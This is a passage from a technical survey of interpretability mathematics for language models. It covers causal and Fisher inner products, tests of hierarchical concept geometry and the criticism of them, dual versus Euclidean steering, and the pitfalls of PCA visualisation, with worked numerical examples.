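For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and projected the left-out pair onto it. The left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The one exception was the concept thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats", which seems to have no linear representation.

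They then computed the inner product between each pair of concept directions. Most were close to zero. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten verb concepts and the four language pairs. Capitalisation had a noticeable inner product with three of the language pairs but not with French⇒Spanish. This may be because French and Spanish have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

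In Llama 2, the Euclidean inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal, which surprised Park and colleagues, but the causal inner product did better in some cases. Frequent⇒infrequent, as in "bad" and "terrible", had high Euclidean inner products with many separable concepts, and its causal inner products with them were much lower. English⇒French had a low Euclidean inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, although all three involve French, and a high causal one. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product didn't reflect the concepts' meanings, but the causal one still did.

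The probe directions also worked on text. French⇒Spanish, estimated from word pairs alone, separated passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia, and male⇒female did not.

The steering experiment added αΣ⁻¹γ̄_W to the context embeddings of 15 prompts that the model would have continued with "king". Steering in the male⇒female direction raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" and left the odds of "King" relative to "king" about the same. After "Long live the", "queen" was the most likely next token once α reached 0.2. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely token at α = 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second.

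The steering test provides less independent evidence than it seems to, because a concept that passes the projection test must also pass this one. By the log-odds formula, the added vector changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by α γ̄_WᵀΣ⁻¹(γ_queen − γ_king) for any prompt, which is the projection from the first experiment multiplied by α. The steering test does confirm that the directions can control the output.

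### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as whether a word refers to an animal, have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the theory to such concepts. They give "animal" a vector with a definite length. Adding this vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "cat" against "dog". This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the vector. With a suitable origin, every other word has a dot product of zero.

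Steps down a hierarchy are therefore orthogonal to the vector for the level above. The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" must be orthogonal to the vector for "animal", because making the output more animal-like shouldn't favour either group. For the same reason, the step from "animal" to "mammal" must be orthogonal to "animal". The vectors for categories such as mammal, bird and fish should form the corners of a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron to any number of dimensions.

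They tested this on the whitened unembeddings of Gemma-2B, which cover 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. As predicted, the cosine between a category's vector and the vector from that category to a subcategory was close to zero. Results for Llama 3 8B were similar.

They also found that steering with a vector of length one in the plant⇒animal direction raised the log-odds of an animal word against a plant word by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds of a reptile word against a mammal word by only −0.06. The standard deviation of the change across reptile–mammal pairs was 1.22. After whitening, any vector of length one changes the log-odds between two random tokens with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The plant⇒animal direction therefore affects individual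 reptile–mammal pairs nearly as much as an arbitrary direction affects random pairs, but does not systematically favor reptiles or mammals.

### Random concepts

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the orthogonality and the simplices appear for almost any set of words. Using the original code, the critics added five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. One contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories produced the same kinds of plot as the animal categories. The animal categories also still produced these kinds of plot when the critics replaced Gemma's unembeddings with random, untrained ones.

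They explain this with two cases. In the first, a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. If the unembeddings are linearly independent and we skip the centring step, whitening makes all of them exactly orthogonal and equally long. Any hierarchy that one invents then satisfies the theory. The critics take six tokens, the letters a to f, and declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a alone is a "lant". If the whitened tokens have length one, the vector for "blegg" is (a + b + c)/3 and the vector for "lant" is a. The step between them is (2a − b − c)/3, and its dot product with the "blegg" vector is

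(2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0

The words have no meaning, and the model's original unembeddings make no difference to the result.

Real models belong to the second case, with more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all the tokens orthogonal. But random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. To see why, take two random vectors of length one and rotate the space so that the second lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then the first coordinate of the other vector. That vector's d squared coordinates add up to 1, and none is special, so each averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d:

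| Dimensions d | Typical chance cosine 1/√d |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 2,048 (Gemma-2B) | 0.022 |
| 4,096 (Llama 2 7B) | 0.016 |

In 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs of vectors have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03. A cosine of 0.02 between two concepts is therefore no evidence that the model represents them separately.

The argument also weakens the comparison with the Euclidean inner product. Chance cosines are about 1/√d when vectors spread evenly over all d directions. If nearly all the variance is spread over only 100 directions, they are about 0.1, even in a space with thousands of dimensions. Whitening evens out the variance, so it lowers cosines between arbitrary concepts as well as meaningful ones. A fair comparison therefore needs a random baseline for each inner product. The test of the 27 concepts had a random baseline for projections but not for orthogonality.

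Simplices are even less informative. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. In 2,048 dimensions, a handful of random category vectors almost always form a simplex.

The critics also plotted words for joy along a direction for sadness and found them centred near zero, although one might expect opposites to have negative values. They conclude that a transformation is a poor tool for studying models if it makes opposites look orthogonal.

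### The reply and the revised baselines

In an online reply, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines but disputed the result about emotions. The critics had not estimated a vector for joy. When Park estimated one with their word lists, the cosine between joy and sadness was 0.22, about ten times the chance level in Gemma-2B. The two vectors are therefore neither orthogonal nor opposite. A positive cosine is plausible because both are emotions.

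The revised version of the paper on hierarchies adds three baselines. The first replaces each category's parent with a random category, so the step might run from "furniture" to "mammal". The cosine between the step and the random parent is then far from zero, which Park and colleagues take to suggest that high dimensions alone don't explain the orthogonality. Lee and colleagues point out that the contrast is nearly trivial. If the child vector c and the random parent r are orthogonal, the step c − r contains −r, so its dot product with r is −‖r‖². If c and r also have the same length, the cosine is −0.71.

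The second baseline shuffles the unembeddings among the tokens. This destroys their meaning but keeps every word in a subcategory inside the parent category. The steps were still orthogonal, which supports the critics. For example, suppose a category has 100 words, 50 of which form a subcategory, and all the word vectors are orthogonal with squared length d. If each category's vector is the average of its word vectors, the dot product of the two averages is 0.01d. The parent's squared length is also 0.01d, so the step between the two averages is orthogonal to the parent. The paper estimated vectors this way in its comparison with the Euclidean inner product, where orthogonality failed without whitening.

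For the third baseline, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the subcategory's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosines stayed close to zero with the real unembeddings but fell to about −0.2 with shuffled ones. The researchers conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

This is the most informative of the three, though it doesn't quite test orthogonality. In the 100-word example, the samples would contain 70 and 35 words and share about 25. The same arithmetic then gives a cosine of −0.24, close to the reported value. The shuffled value differs from zero because averages of unrelated words depend heavily on which words are sampled. The choice of words evidently matters much less for real categories, so the words in a real category must share a common component. The test therefore shows that "mammal"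 contains most of what "animal" words have in common. The remainder could then be orthogonal to "animal" by chance.

Another test in the revised paper shows the common component more directly. Words left out when estimating a category's vector had projections close to the predicted value of 1, while random words had projections near 0. After shuffling, the left-out words were also near 0. Sibling categories such as mammals and birds had clearly positive cosines, which disappeared after shuffling.

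Given this criticism, near-zero cosines and simplices can't be used as evidence about meaning. The criticism doesn't affect the algebra linking probe and steering directions, or the results that depend on large cosines, such as the alignment of held-out word pairs and the blocks of related concepts. In high dimensions, a large cosine between independently estimated directions is unlikely to arise by chance.

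### Word statistics as an explanation

Even if the structure is real, it may have a different cause from the one Park and colleagues propose. They derive the hierarchy's geometry from how steering vectors should behave. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a very similar geometry from how often words appear near each other. After correcting for word frequency, they found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the distance between two words in WordNet. For instance, "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism".

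They built artificial vectors from that curve alone, without a language model. In these vectors, the step from a category to its subcategory was nearly orthogonal to the category, as in Gemma-2B. The baseline for this test used shuffled parents, so it has the weakness Lee and colleagues describe. In their main test, which is stronger, they took small hierarchies from WordNet and predicted the order in which the main directions of variation separate the words, with broad groups such as plants and animals first and finer groups later. Gemma's unembeddings matched these predictions much better with the correct labels than with shuffled ones. The conclusions were similar with and without whitening, so this structure doesn't depend on the causal inner product.

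Nava and Wyart accept that such geometry may be useful to a model but argue that word statistics are enough to produce it. Their theory covers word2vec-style vectors, and they leave open the question of how training a transformer produces the same geometry.

### Inner products for hidden layers

The causal inner product applies only to the last layer and to concepts that single tokens can express. It can't represent "Babe Ruth" as a kind of "baseball player", for example. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which gives this example, instead learns linear maps from a specific concept's representation in an earlier layer to the general concept's representation in a later one. Golechha and colleagues note that traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy also have no obvious pairs of single tokens.

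In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose an inner product for every layer. They assume that activations are sums of a few basic units, called atoms, and look for an inner product that makes the atoms orthogonal and equal in length. If there are as many atoms as dimensions and they form the columns of a matrix D, the inner product's matrix is proportional to (DDᵀ)⁻¹, by the same argument as the first step of Park and colleagues' derivation. In practice, they estimate this atomic inner product without knowing the atoms, as the inverse of the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 activations k from Wikipedia text. Using it is equivalent to whitening the activations without subtracting their mean.

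Hu and colleagues tested the atomic inner product on the activations of 128 named entities in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. Under the Euclidean inner product, the angles between entities were centred well away from 90 degrees. Under the atomic inner product, they were centred on 90 degrees in every model. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the atomic inner product captures the underlying geometry.

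But the estimate produces that result almost by construction. After the transformation, the average squared length of an activation is d. The average dot product between two independent activations is the squared length of the transformed mean, which is always below 1. Therefore, whether or not atoms exist, the average angle will be near 90 degrees for any data that resemble the sample used for the estimate, including random vectors with the same mean and covariance.

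The theoretical motivation is also weaker inside the network than at the output. Hu and colleagues argue that any invertible matrix can be applied at every hidden layer, as it can at the softmax. But in models with RMSNorm, such as Llama and Gemma, the residual stream allows only rotations and uniform scaling.

They then look for atoms with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Their version reproduced 99.9% of the variance in the activations. It also met their stability criterion for 99.8% of units, compared with 68.2% for features from existing autoencoders and 0.5% for single neurons.

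The reconstruction result doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, but the stability criterion does. If at most K units are active at once, the criterion requires cosines between units to be below 1/(2K − 1). For K = 10 the limit is 0.053, while random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma2-2B have typical cosines of about 0.021. For K = 50 the limit is 0.010, which most random pairs would exceed. The stability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score random directions would get at the same K.

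## Distance measured by the model's output probabilities

The covariance-based inner products are constant, so they give a displacement the same length wherever it starts, even though its effect on the model's output depends on the starting point. If the model is almost certain of the next token, a change to the context embedding λ may hardly alter the probabilities, but the same change would alter them a lot in a less certain context. Park and colleagues therefore propose in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* to treat two context embeddings as close when they yield similar next-token probabilities. This distance depends only on the outputs, so no reparameterisation can change it.

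### From KL divergence to a local inner product

KL divergence compares the two sets of probabilities:

KL(λ₀ ‖ λ₁) = Σ_y P(y | λ₀) log [P(y | λ₀) / P(y | λ₁)]

It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For a softmax model it has a simple geometric form. Let A(λ) = log Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y) be the log-normaliser, the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula. Then log P(y | λ) = λ·γ_y − A(λ), and substituting this gives

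KL(λ₀ ‖ λ₁) = A(λ₁) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ₁ − λ₀)

where φ(λ) = Σ_y P(y | λ) γ_y is the expected unembedding, the average of all unembeddings weighted by their current probabilities. It is also the gradient of A, which means that its entries are the slopes of A in each coordinate. The KL divergence is therefore the height of A at λ₁ above the plane that touches A at λ₀. Mathematicians call a gap of this kind, between a function that curves upwards and its tangent plane, a Bregman divergence.

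In the simplest example, λ is a single number and there are two tokens, with unembeddings 0 and 1. The second token has probability σ(λ), and A(λ) = log(1 + e^λ).

| Step in λ | Probability of the second token | KL divergence | Half the variance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.500 to 0.731 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.9933 to 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |

Both steps have Euclidean length 1, but the KL divergence of the first is about 49 times larger. KL divergence also depends on direction, since going back from 1 to 0 gives 0.111.

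The last column is an approximation for small steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, give a short proof that for a small step Δ

KL(λ ‖ λ + Δ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀH(λ)Δ

where H(λ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings when each token counts in proportion to its current probability. In the example this is just the variance p(1 − p). So there is an inner product at every point, but it changes from point to point. Such a varying inner product is a Riemannian metric, and this one is the Fisher information metric. If all tokens had the same probability, H would equal the constant matrix Σ from the causal inner product.

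Under this metric, the length of a step also depends on its direction. In the earlier example with "king", "queen" and "the", the context embedding (2, 1) gave probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small step from there along (1, −1) moves probability between the two likely tokens, while a small step along (1, 1) raises both relative to the unlikely "the". For steps of equal Euclidean length, the KL divergence is about nine times as large along (1, −1) as along (1, 1).

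Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, uses Chentsov's theorem to justify measuring distance with the Fisher metric. Suppose we split "the" into two tokens and toss a coin to decide which one appears. The coin toss adds no information about the context, so the distances between contexts should stay the same. The Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, that keeps distances the same under every split of this kind. The theorem concerns small steps, so it doesn't favor KL divergence over the several other measures that have the same local metric. Applying the theorem here also assumes that output distributions are the right things to compare.

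### Two kinds of straight line

Every context embedding λ has an expected unembedding φ(λ), and each determines the other if the differences between unembeddings span the space. Park and colleagues call λ the primal coordinates and φ(λ) the dual coordinates of the same distribution. A path that is straight in one set of coordinates is usually curved in the other, so the midpoint between two contexts usually depends on which coordinates are used.

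Primal interpolation averages the embeddings. This averages the logits, so each token's probability at the midpoint is proportional to the square root of the product of its two original probabilities. A token needs support from both contexts to do well. Dual interpolation averages the expected unembeddings, which tends to mix the two distributions. With two dimensions and three tokens whose unembeddings don't lie on one line, the dual midpoint is exactly the average:

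| | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First context | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Second context | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Primal midpoint | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Dual midpoint | 0.405 | 0.405 | 0.19 |

Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real models. Between a context that made "Paris" likely and one that made "Berlin" likely, primal interpolation favoured "the" and "called", which fit both contexts. They also tested MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Here the caption supplies λ, and the images take the place of the output tokens. Halfway between "a black dog" and "a white dog", primal interpolation favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog, while dual interpolation kept pictures of black dogs and pictures of white dogs probable.

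They compare primal interpolation to a logical AND and dual interpolation to an OR. Their proposition implies that the dual path gives the best approximation to a mixture of the two distributions, measured by KL divergence, among the distributions the softmax can produce. This is weaker than their statement that the dual version is a mixture, because a language model with hundreds of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions can't produce most mixtures.

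The dual midpoint can be a poor approximation of the mixture. Suppose λ is a single number and three tokens have unembeddings 0, 1 and 2. The first token has probability 0.993 at λ = −5, and the third has that probability at λ = 5. An equal mixture of these two distributions gives the middle token a probability below 0.01. The dual midpoint must have an expected unembedding of 1, which requires λ = 0. At λ = 0 each token has probability one third, including the middle token, which is unlikely in both contexts.

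### Dual steering

A linear probe w is not a displacement, which is why Park and colleagues call adding it to an activation a type mismatch. It is of the same type as the unembeddings and their average φ(λ), so they add the probe to φ(λ) instead:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + t w

They call this dual steering, and they call adding w to λ itself Euclidean steering. If a reparameterisation multiplies the unembeddings by a matrix A, it multiplies both φ and w by A, so the equation still holds in the new coordinates.

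Suppose, for example, that "father" has the unembedding (−1, 1), "mother" (1, 1) and "friend" (0, 0). The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are twice the first coordinate of λ, so the probe is (2, 0). We start at λ = (−2, 0), where "father" has a probability of 0.87, "friend" 0.12 and "mother" 0.02. Euclidean steering moves λ in a straight line through (0, 0), where the probability of "friend" has risen to one third, equal to that of the other two tokens. Dual steering changes only the first coordinate of φ. The second coordinate, which here is the total probability of "father" and "mother", stays fixed, so "friend" stays at 0.12. This takes λ through (0, 1.32) instead of (0, 0). Both paths reach (2, 0), where "mother" has a probability of 0.87.

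The theorem behind the method has two parts. The first concerns the λ that satisfy w·λ = c, where c is a target reading for the probe. Among these, we want the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original. By the Bregman formula, this λ minimises A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ on that set. At a minimum, the gradient φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) must be perpendicular to every direction within the set, so it is a multiple of w. Dual steering therefore leads to the minimum if one exists.

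The second part, about everything other than the concept, needs two assumptions. First, the probe's output σ(w·λ + b) must equal the probability of the concept for every λ. Second, the distribution must factorise. For example, the probability of "mother" must be the probability of "female" times the probability of "parent", the split between female and male must be the same for "sister" and "brother" as for "mother" and "father", and the probability of "friend" must not involve gender. The total KL divergence is then the sum of one term for the change in gender and one for the change in the off-target distribution over "parent", "sibling", "friend" and so on. All λ with the same probe reading have the same gender term, so among them, the λ with the smallest total also has the smallest off-target change.

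### Steps when the model is confident

The expected unembedding φ is a weighted average of the unembeddings, so it always lies within the region they enclose. Adding a large multiple of w would take it outside that region. Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps Δ in λ, each of which should satisfy H(λ)Δ = εw for a small number ε.

This equation often has no solution. If only "father" and "uncle" have any noticeable probability, H contains almost no variation except along the difference between those two unembeddings, and it can't produce a step towards "mother". The remedy is to add a small number α to the diagonal and solve

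(H(λ) + αI)v = w

Each step then moves λ a fixed distance along v, after which the researchers recompute H. They used α = 0.005 and computed H using only the 20,000 most likely of about 262,000 tokens.

Adding αI brings back some of the geometry that the method was meant to avoid. Where H is tiny compared with α, v is almost parallel to w, and the step is nearly the same as in Euclidean steering. The matrix αI is the ordinary dot product multiplied by α, so it depends on the choice of coordinates. Picozzi tested this for a similar update at earlier layers. After a change of coordinates, the steering direction stayed the same if the added matrix was transformed too, but using the identity matrix again in the new coordinates gave a substantially different direction.

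### Results on Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2

For the language model Gemma-3-4B, Park and colleagues steered context embeddings from web text towards different verb forms or from English to French. They built each probe twice, once as the difference between the average λ of contexts with and without the concept, and once as the difference between the average φ. For MetaCLIP-2, they used photographs and artificial pictures of coloured shapes, with concepts such as dog⇒cat and blue⇒red.

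They compared the methods at equal probability of the target concept, using three measures of unwanted change:

- the total probability of all the word pairs that express the concept, which should stay constant
- the KL divergence between the off-target distributions before and after steering
- the change in the ranking of the off-target outcomes, with more weight on outcomes that were likely at the start

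Dual steering did better on all three for English⇒French, yellow⇒green and carrot⇒broccoli. In one example the context ended "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", which Gemma would continue with "maintain" or "operate". Dual steering moved probability directly to "maintains" and "operates", while Euclidean steering moved much of it to the word "to" along the way. In MetaCLIP-2, when Euclidean steering moved from "a photo of one cat" towards dogs, the top image at one stage showed a cat and a dog together.

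The KL measure favours dual steering because the method minimises something close to it, so the other two measures are better evidence. Euclidean steering also did well in some cases, often when the probe was the difference between average context embeddings. For several concepts, it then kept both the total probability of the word pairs and the off-target KL divergence steady, though the ranking could still shift. This makes sense because such a probe is a displacement, so it can be added to λ without a type mismatch.

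The assumption about the probe did not hold in practice. At the same probe reading, steered embeddings usually had a lower probability of the concept than embeddings from real text. Dual steering still caused less off-target change overall, but the theorem can't fully explain why. The theory also covers only the softmax layer, while people usually steer in the middle of the network.

### Pulling the metric back to earlier layers

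To extend the Fisher metric to an activation h in an earlier layer, we need to know how a small change δ in h affects λ. The Jacobian J is the matrix of these sensitivities: its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of λ per unit change in coordinate j of h. To a good approximation, λ changes by Jδ, so

KL ≈ ½ (Jδ)ᵀH(Jδ) = ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

Mathematicians call G the pullback of the Fisher metric. G measures a change in h by how much the change affects the output probabilities. If a reparameterisation replaces h with Ah, then δ becomes Aδ and G becomes A⁻ᵀGA⁻¹, so δᵀGδ keeps its value. The distance that Yao and colleagues proposed for attention keys similarly compares keys by their effect on attention scores instead of output probabilities.

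For example, suppose the rest of the network computes λ = 3h₁ from an activation (h₁, h₂) and then applies the two-token softmax. At λ = 0 the variance is 0.25, so a step of 0.1 in h₁ produces a KL divergence of about ½ × 9 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.011. A step in h₂ doesn't change λ, so its KL divergence is zero. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes directions like h₂ as locally indistinguishable in their effect on predictions. Two different activations can therefore be at distance zero, so the pullback is not strictly a metric.

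That paper uses the pullback only as motivation and doesn't compute it. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives the Fisher metric for the last layer, but its experiments measure other quantities, such as how many dimensions the activations occupy. Three other papers from 2026 did compute the pullback.

The formula is accurate for small changes. Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, layer and prompt, covering 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and all ratios were between 0.95 and 1.22.

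Wang and colleagues measured how far G is from the Euclidean metric. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, the closest multiple of the identity matrix differed from G by more than 97% at each of the four layers they tested. The effective rank of G would be 768 if all directions affected the output equally and 1 if only one did. They found that it was about 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 dimensions, it was between 3 and 6, but for these models they approximated G with only 50 directions.

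### Larger changes

G describes distances only near the point where it is computed. In the two-token example, the variance at λ = 5 gives an estimated KL divergence of 0.33 for a move to λ = −5, but the true value is 4.93. The estimate is too low because most of the change in the probabilities happens around λ = 0, where the variance is much higher.

In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with realistic changes. They made 50 variants of each of 200 messages they had written to an imaginary bank's chatbot, replacing a single token each time. They pulled the Fisher metric all the way back to the message's token embeddings. For each message, they checked whether various distances ranked the pairs of variants in the same order as the KL divergence between the model's outputs, averaged over both directions. The table shows the average rank correlations.

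| Distance between two prompts | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, measured at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, added up along the straight line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Cosine distance did about as badly as Euclidean distance. Replacing a single token is evidently a large enough change for the Fisher metric to vary a lot along the line between the two embeddings. Near the middle of that line, the Fisher length of the same displacement was about 1.6 times its value at the ends in Qwen and about four times in GPT-2. No real token has an embedding there, so the high sensitivity occurs at points that are never inputs to the model in normal use.

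The high correlations in the last row are partly expected, because adding up the metric along a line gives the length of the path that the output distribution takes, which should be related to the distance between its endpoints. Computing this length also saves no work, since running the model once on each prompt gives the true KL divergence. Only the version measured at one prompt could save work, by predicting the effects of edits without running the model on them. When Cavanagh and colleagues used that version to rank the 50 variants by how much each changed the output of the original message, it scored 0.22 for Qwen, about the same as Euclidean distance at 0.21. It did better for GPT-2, scoring 0.35 against 0.06 for Euclidean distance.

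### Steering with the pulled-back metric

The metric can also guide steering at earlier layers. Let q be the gradient of a concept's score with respect to h. Among small steps δ that raise the score by a fixed amount, the one with the smallest predicted KL divergence is proportional to G⁻¹q, or (G + αI)⁻¹q in practice, whereas Euclidean steering moves along q.

Wang and colleagues compared the two for three verb endings, recomputing the direction after each step. When both versions gave the target form the same probability, the Euclidean version caused more KL divergence among unrelated tokens, by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. The results varied a lot, and in Llama the Euclidean version did better in about 30% of cases. In the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant in the deepest layers they tested, about three quarters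 of the way through.

Picozzi reports larger gains, with 11 to 127 times less KL divergence for the same change in the target. Picozzi added up the output changes over all the small steps, whereas Wang and colleagues measured only unrelated tokens at the end point, so the two results are not comparable. Picozzi also found that the advantage was greatest in early and middle layers and shrank near the output. With larger steps, the advantage fell from 92% to 76% of what the metric had predicted.

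G changes with every prompt, which is a practical drawback. Picozzi therefore averaged G over four reference prompts and computed one fixed update from four other prompts. On new prompts, this update still shifted the model towards true statements or away from sycophancy. It also disturbed continuations of the reference prompts about three to six times less than a Euclidean update. These tests used four models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

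### Comparing models by their outputs

Output distances also make it possible to compare models whose internal vectors have nothing in common. Picozzi gave the same texts to ten models of different designs and, within each model, computed the distance between every pair of texts as

d(P, Q) = 2 arccos Σ_y √(P(y) Q(y))

This is the length of the shortest path between two distributions under the Fisher metric, when the path may pass through any distribution. The models' rankings of these distances had an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.62 for cosine distances between activations in their middle layers. Some of that agreement is expected, because training pushes all the models towards the same probabilities. Picozzi notes that under suitable conditions, the outputs of models that predict well must converge, but their activations need not.

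### What next-token closeness misses

Two contexts can be close in this sense but differ in meaning. A model may be almost certain of "Paris" both after "The capital of France is" and after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The KL divergence between the two output distributions is then close to zero, although the sentences are about different facts. Mabrok points out that the Fisher metric shrinks toward zero wherever the model is this confident, and suggests adding a small multiple of the Euclidean metric, which makes the distance depend on the coordinates again.

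Two contexts can also be far apart even when they mean nearly the same thing. If the model assigns "big" a probability of 0.99 and "large" 0.01 after one context, and the reverse after another, the KL divergence between the two distributions is 4.5. It would be just as large if "Tuesday" replaced "large", because KL divergence doesn't depend on how similar the tokens are in meaning.

The pulled-back metric can also miss information stored in earlier layers. At the last layer, the model uses λ only to compute the next-token distribution, but attention at later positions also uses activations from earlier layers. An activation might hold a name that the model uses ten words later but that has no influence on the next word. The metric would then assign zero length to the direction that stores the name. Measuring the effect on whole continuations, as Picozzi did for the reference prompts, can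 detect changes along such directions, but it takes more computation.

Small differences between nearly equal output probabilities can carry a lot of information. Picozzi cites a proof that, under mild conditions, different prompts almost surely give different activations in standard transformers, and experiments that reconstructed much of a prompt from the next-token distribution alone. A linear probe might therefore distinguish two activations even when they produce nearly the same output probabilities.

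## Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, whereas cosines, covariance-based inner products and output distances compare two vectors at a time. Mu and Viswanath used PCA to find dominant directions and delete them. More often, researchers keep those directions and discard the others so that they can plot vectors with thousands of dimensions on a page.

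### The calculation

PCA has four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ of the vectors and subtract it from each of them.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ over all vectors x.
3. Find the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions v for which Σv = λv. They are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Sort them from the largest variance to the smallest. These directions are the principal components.
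4. Take the dot product of each centred vector with the first few components. The results are its coordinates in the plot.

The four unembeddings from the whitening example are "king" (−3, −3), "queen" (1, −1), "roi" (−1, 1) and "reine" (3, 3). Their mean is zero, and Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). The first component is (0.71, 0.71), with variance 9, and the second is (0.71, −0.71), with variance 1, so the first holds 90% of the variance. The line along the first component has the smallest total squared distance from the four points. A plot of that component alone puts "king" at −4.24 and "reine" at 4.24, but it shows "queen" and "roi" as the same point, at 0.

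### Four assumptions

PCA uses the ordinary dot product to measure variance and to decide which directions are perpendicular. Doubling the second coordinate of every unembedding and halving the second coordinate of every context embedding leaves all output probabilities the same, but it changes the rows of Σ from (5, 4) and (4, 5) to (5, 8) and (8, 20). The first component turns from 45 to 67 degrees and becomes (0.40, 0.92), and "queen" and "roi" now score −1.44 and 1.44 on it. This dependence on coordinates doesn't arise in the residual stream of an RMSNorm model with folded gains, because the only changes there that leave the outputs the same are rotations and uniform scaling. Whitening also removes the dependence, but it gives every direction the same variance, so PCA can no longer rank them.

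PCA also treats variance as a sign of importance. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) warn that this assumption may fail for data with strongly nonlinear structure.

PCA also assumes that the axes worth plotting are at right angles. If data points lie along two lines that cross at 60 degrees, the first component runs midway between the lines and the second is perpendicular to it, so neither component matches a line. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show that a single oval cloud, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur can have identical principal components.

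The components also depend on which inputs the researcher includes, and a few unusual vectors can determine them. For example, massive activations can give one token's vector a length of about 3,000 when the others have lengths of about 30. One such vector among 1,000 adds about 9,000 to the total variance, while all the others together add about 900. The first component then points almost exactly along that vector. A large offset shared by all the vectors can also dominate the first component if the researcher doesn't centre the data. Ning and colleagues skipped centring in their plots of GPT-2 and LLaMA to keep the origin in place.

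### Circles and arches from smooth similarity

The coordinates in a PCA plot depend only on the dot products between the centred vectors. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) describe a related method, classical scaling, in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*. It converts a table of distances between items into a table of dot products, then takes the eigenvectors of the dot-product table. With Euclidean distances, it gives the same result as PCA. A regular pattern in the dot products therefore produces a regular shape in the plot.

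Suppose the similarity of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the yearly cycle. Give month i the angle θ_i = 30° × i, and let f(m) be the similarity of two months m steps apart. To check that a cosine wave is an eigenvector of the similarity table, multiply each month's similarity to month i by the wave's value at that month, and add up. The two months m steps before and after month i have the same similarity to it, and

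cos(θ_i + 30°m) + cos(θ_i − 30°m) = 2 cos(30°m) cos θ_i

So every pair contributes a multiple of cos θ_i, which makes the total a multiple of cos θ_i. The same argument works for a sine wave, which has the same eigenvalue, and for waves that repeat several times a year. If similarity declines smoothly with separation, the slowest waves usually have the largest eigenvalues. The first two components are then a cosine and a sine with equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

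For example, give each month a list of twelve numbers, with a 1 for itself and each of the next five months and a 0 for the rest. January is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of two months is then 6 minus their separation. PCA gives:

| Components | Waves per year | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 83% |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 11% |
| 5 and 6 | 5 | 6% |

In the first two components, the months are evenly spaced around a circle, although each vector contains only zeros and ones. The third component rises and falls three times around the circle.

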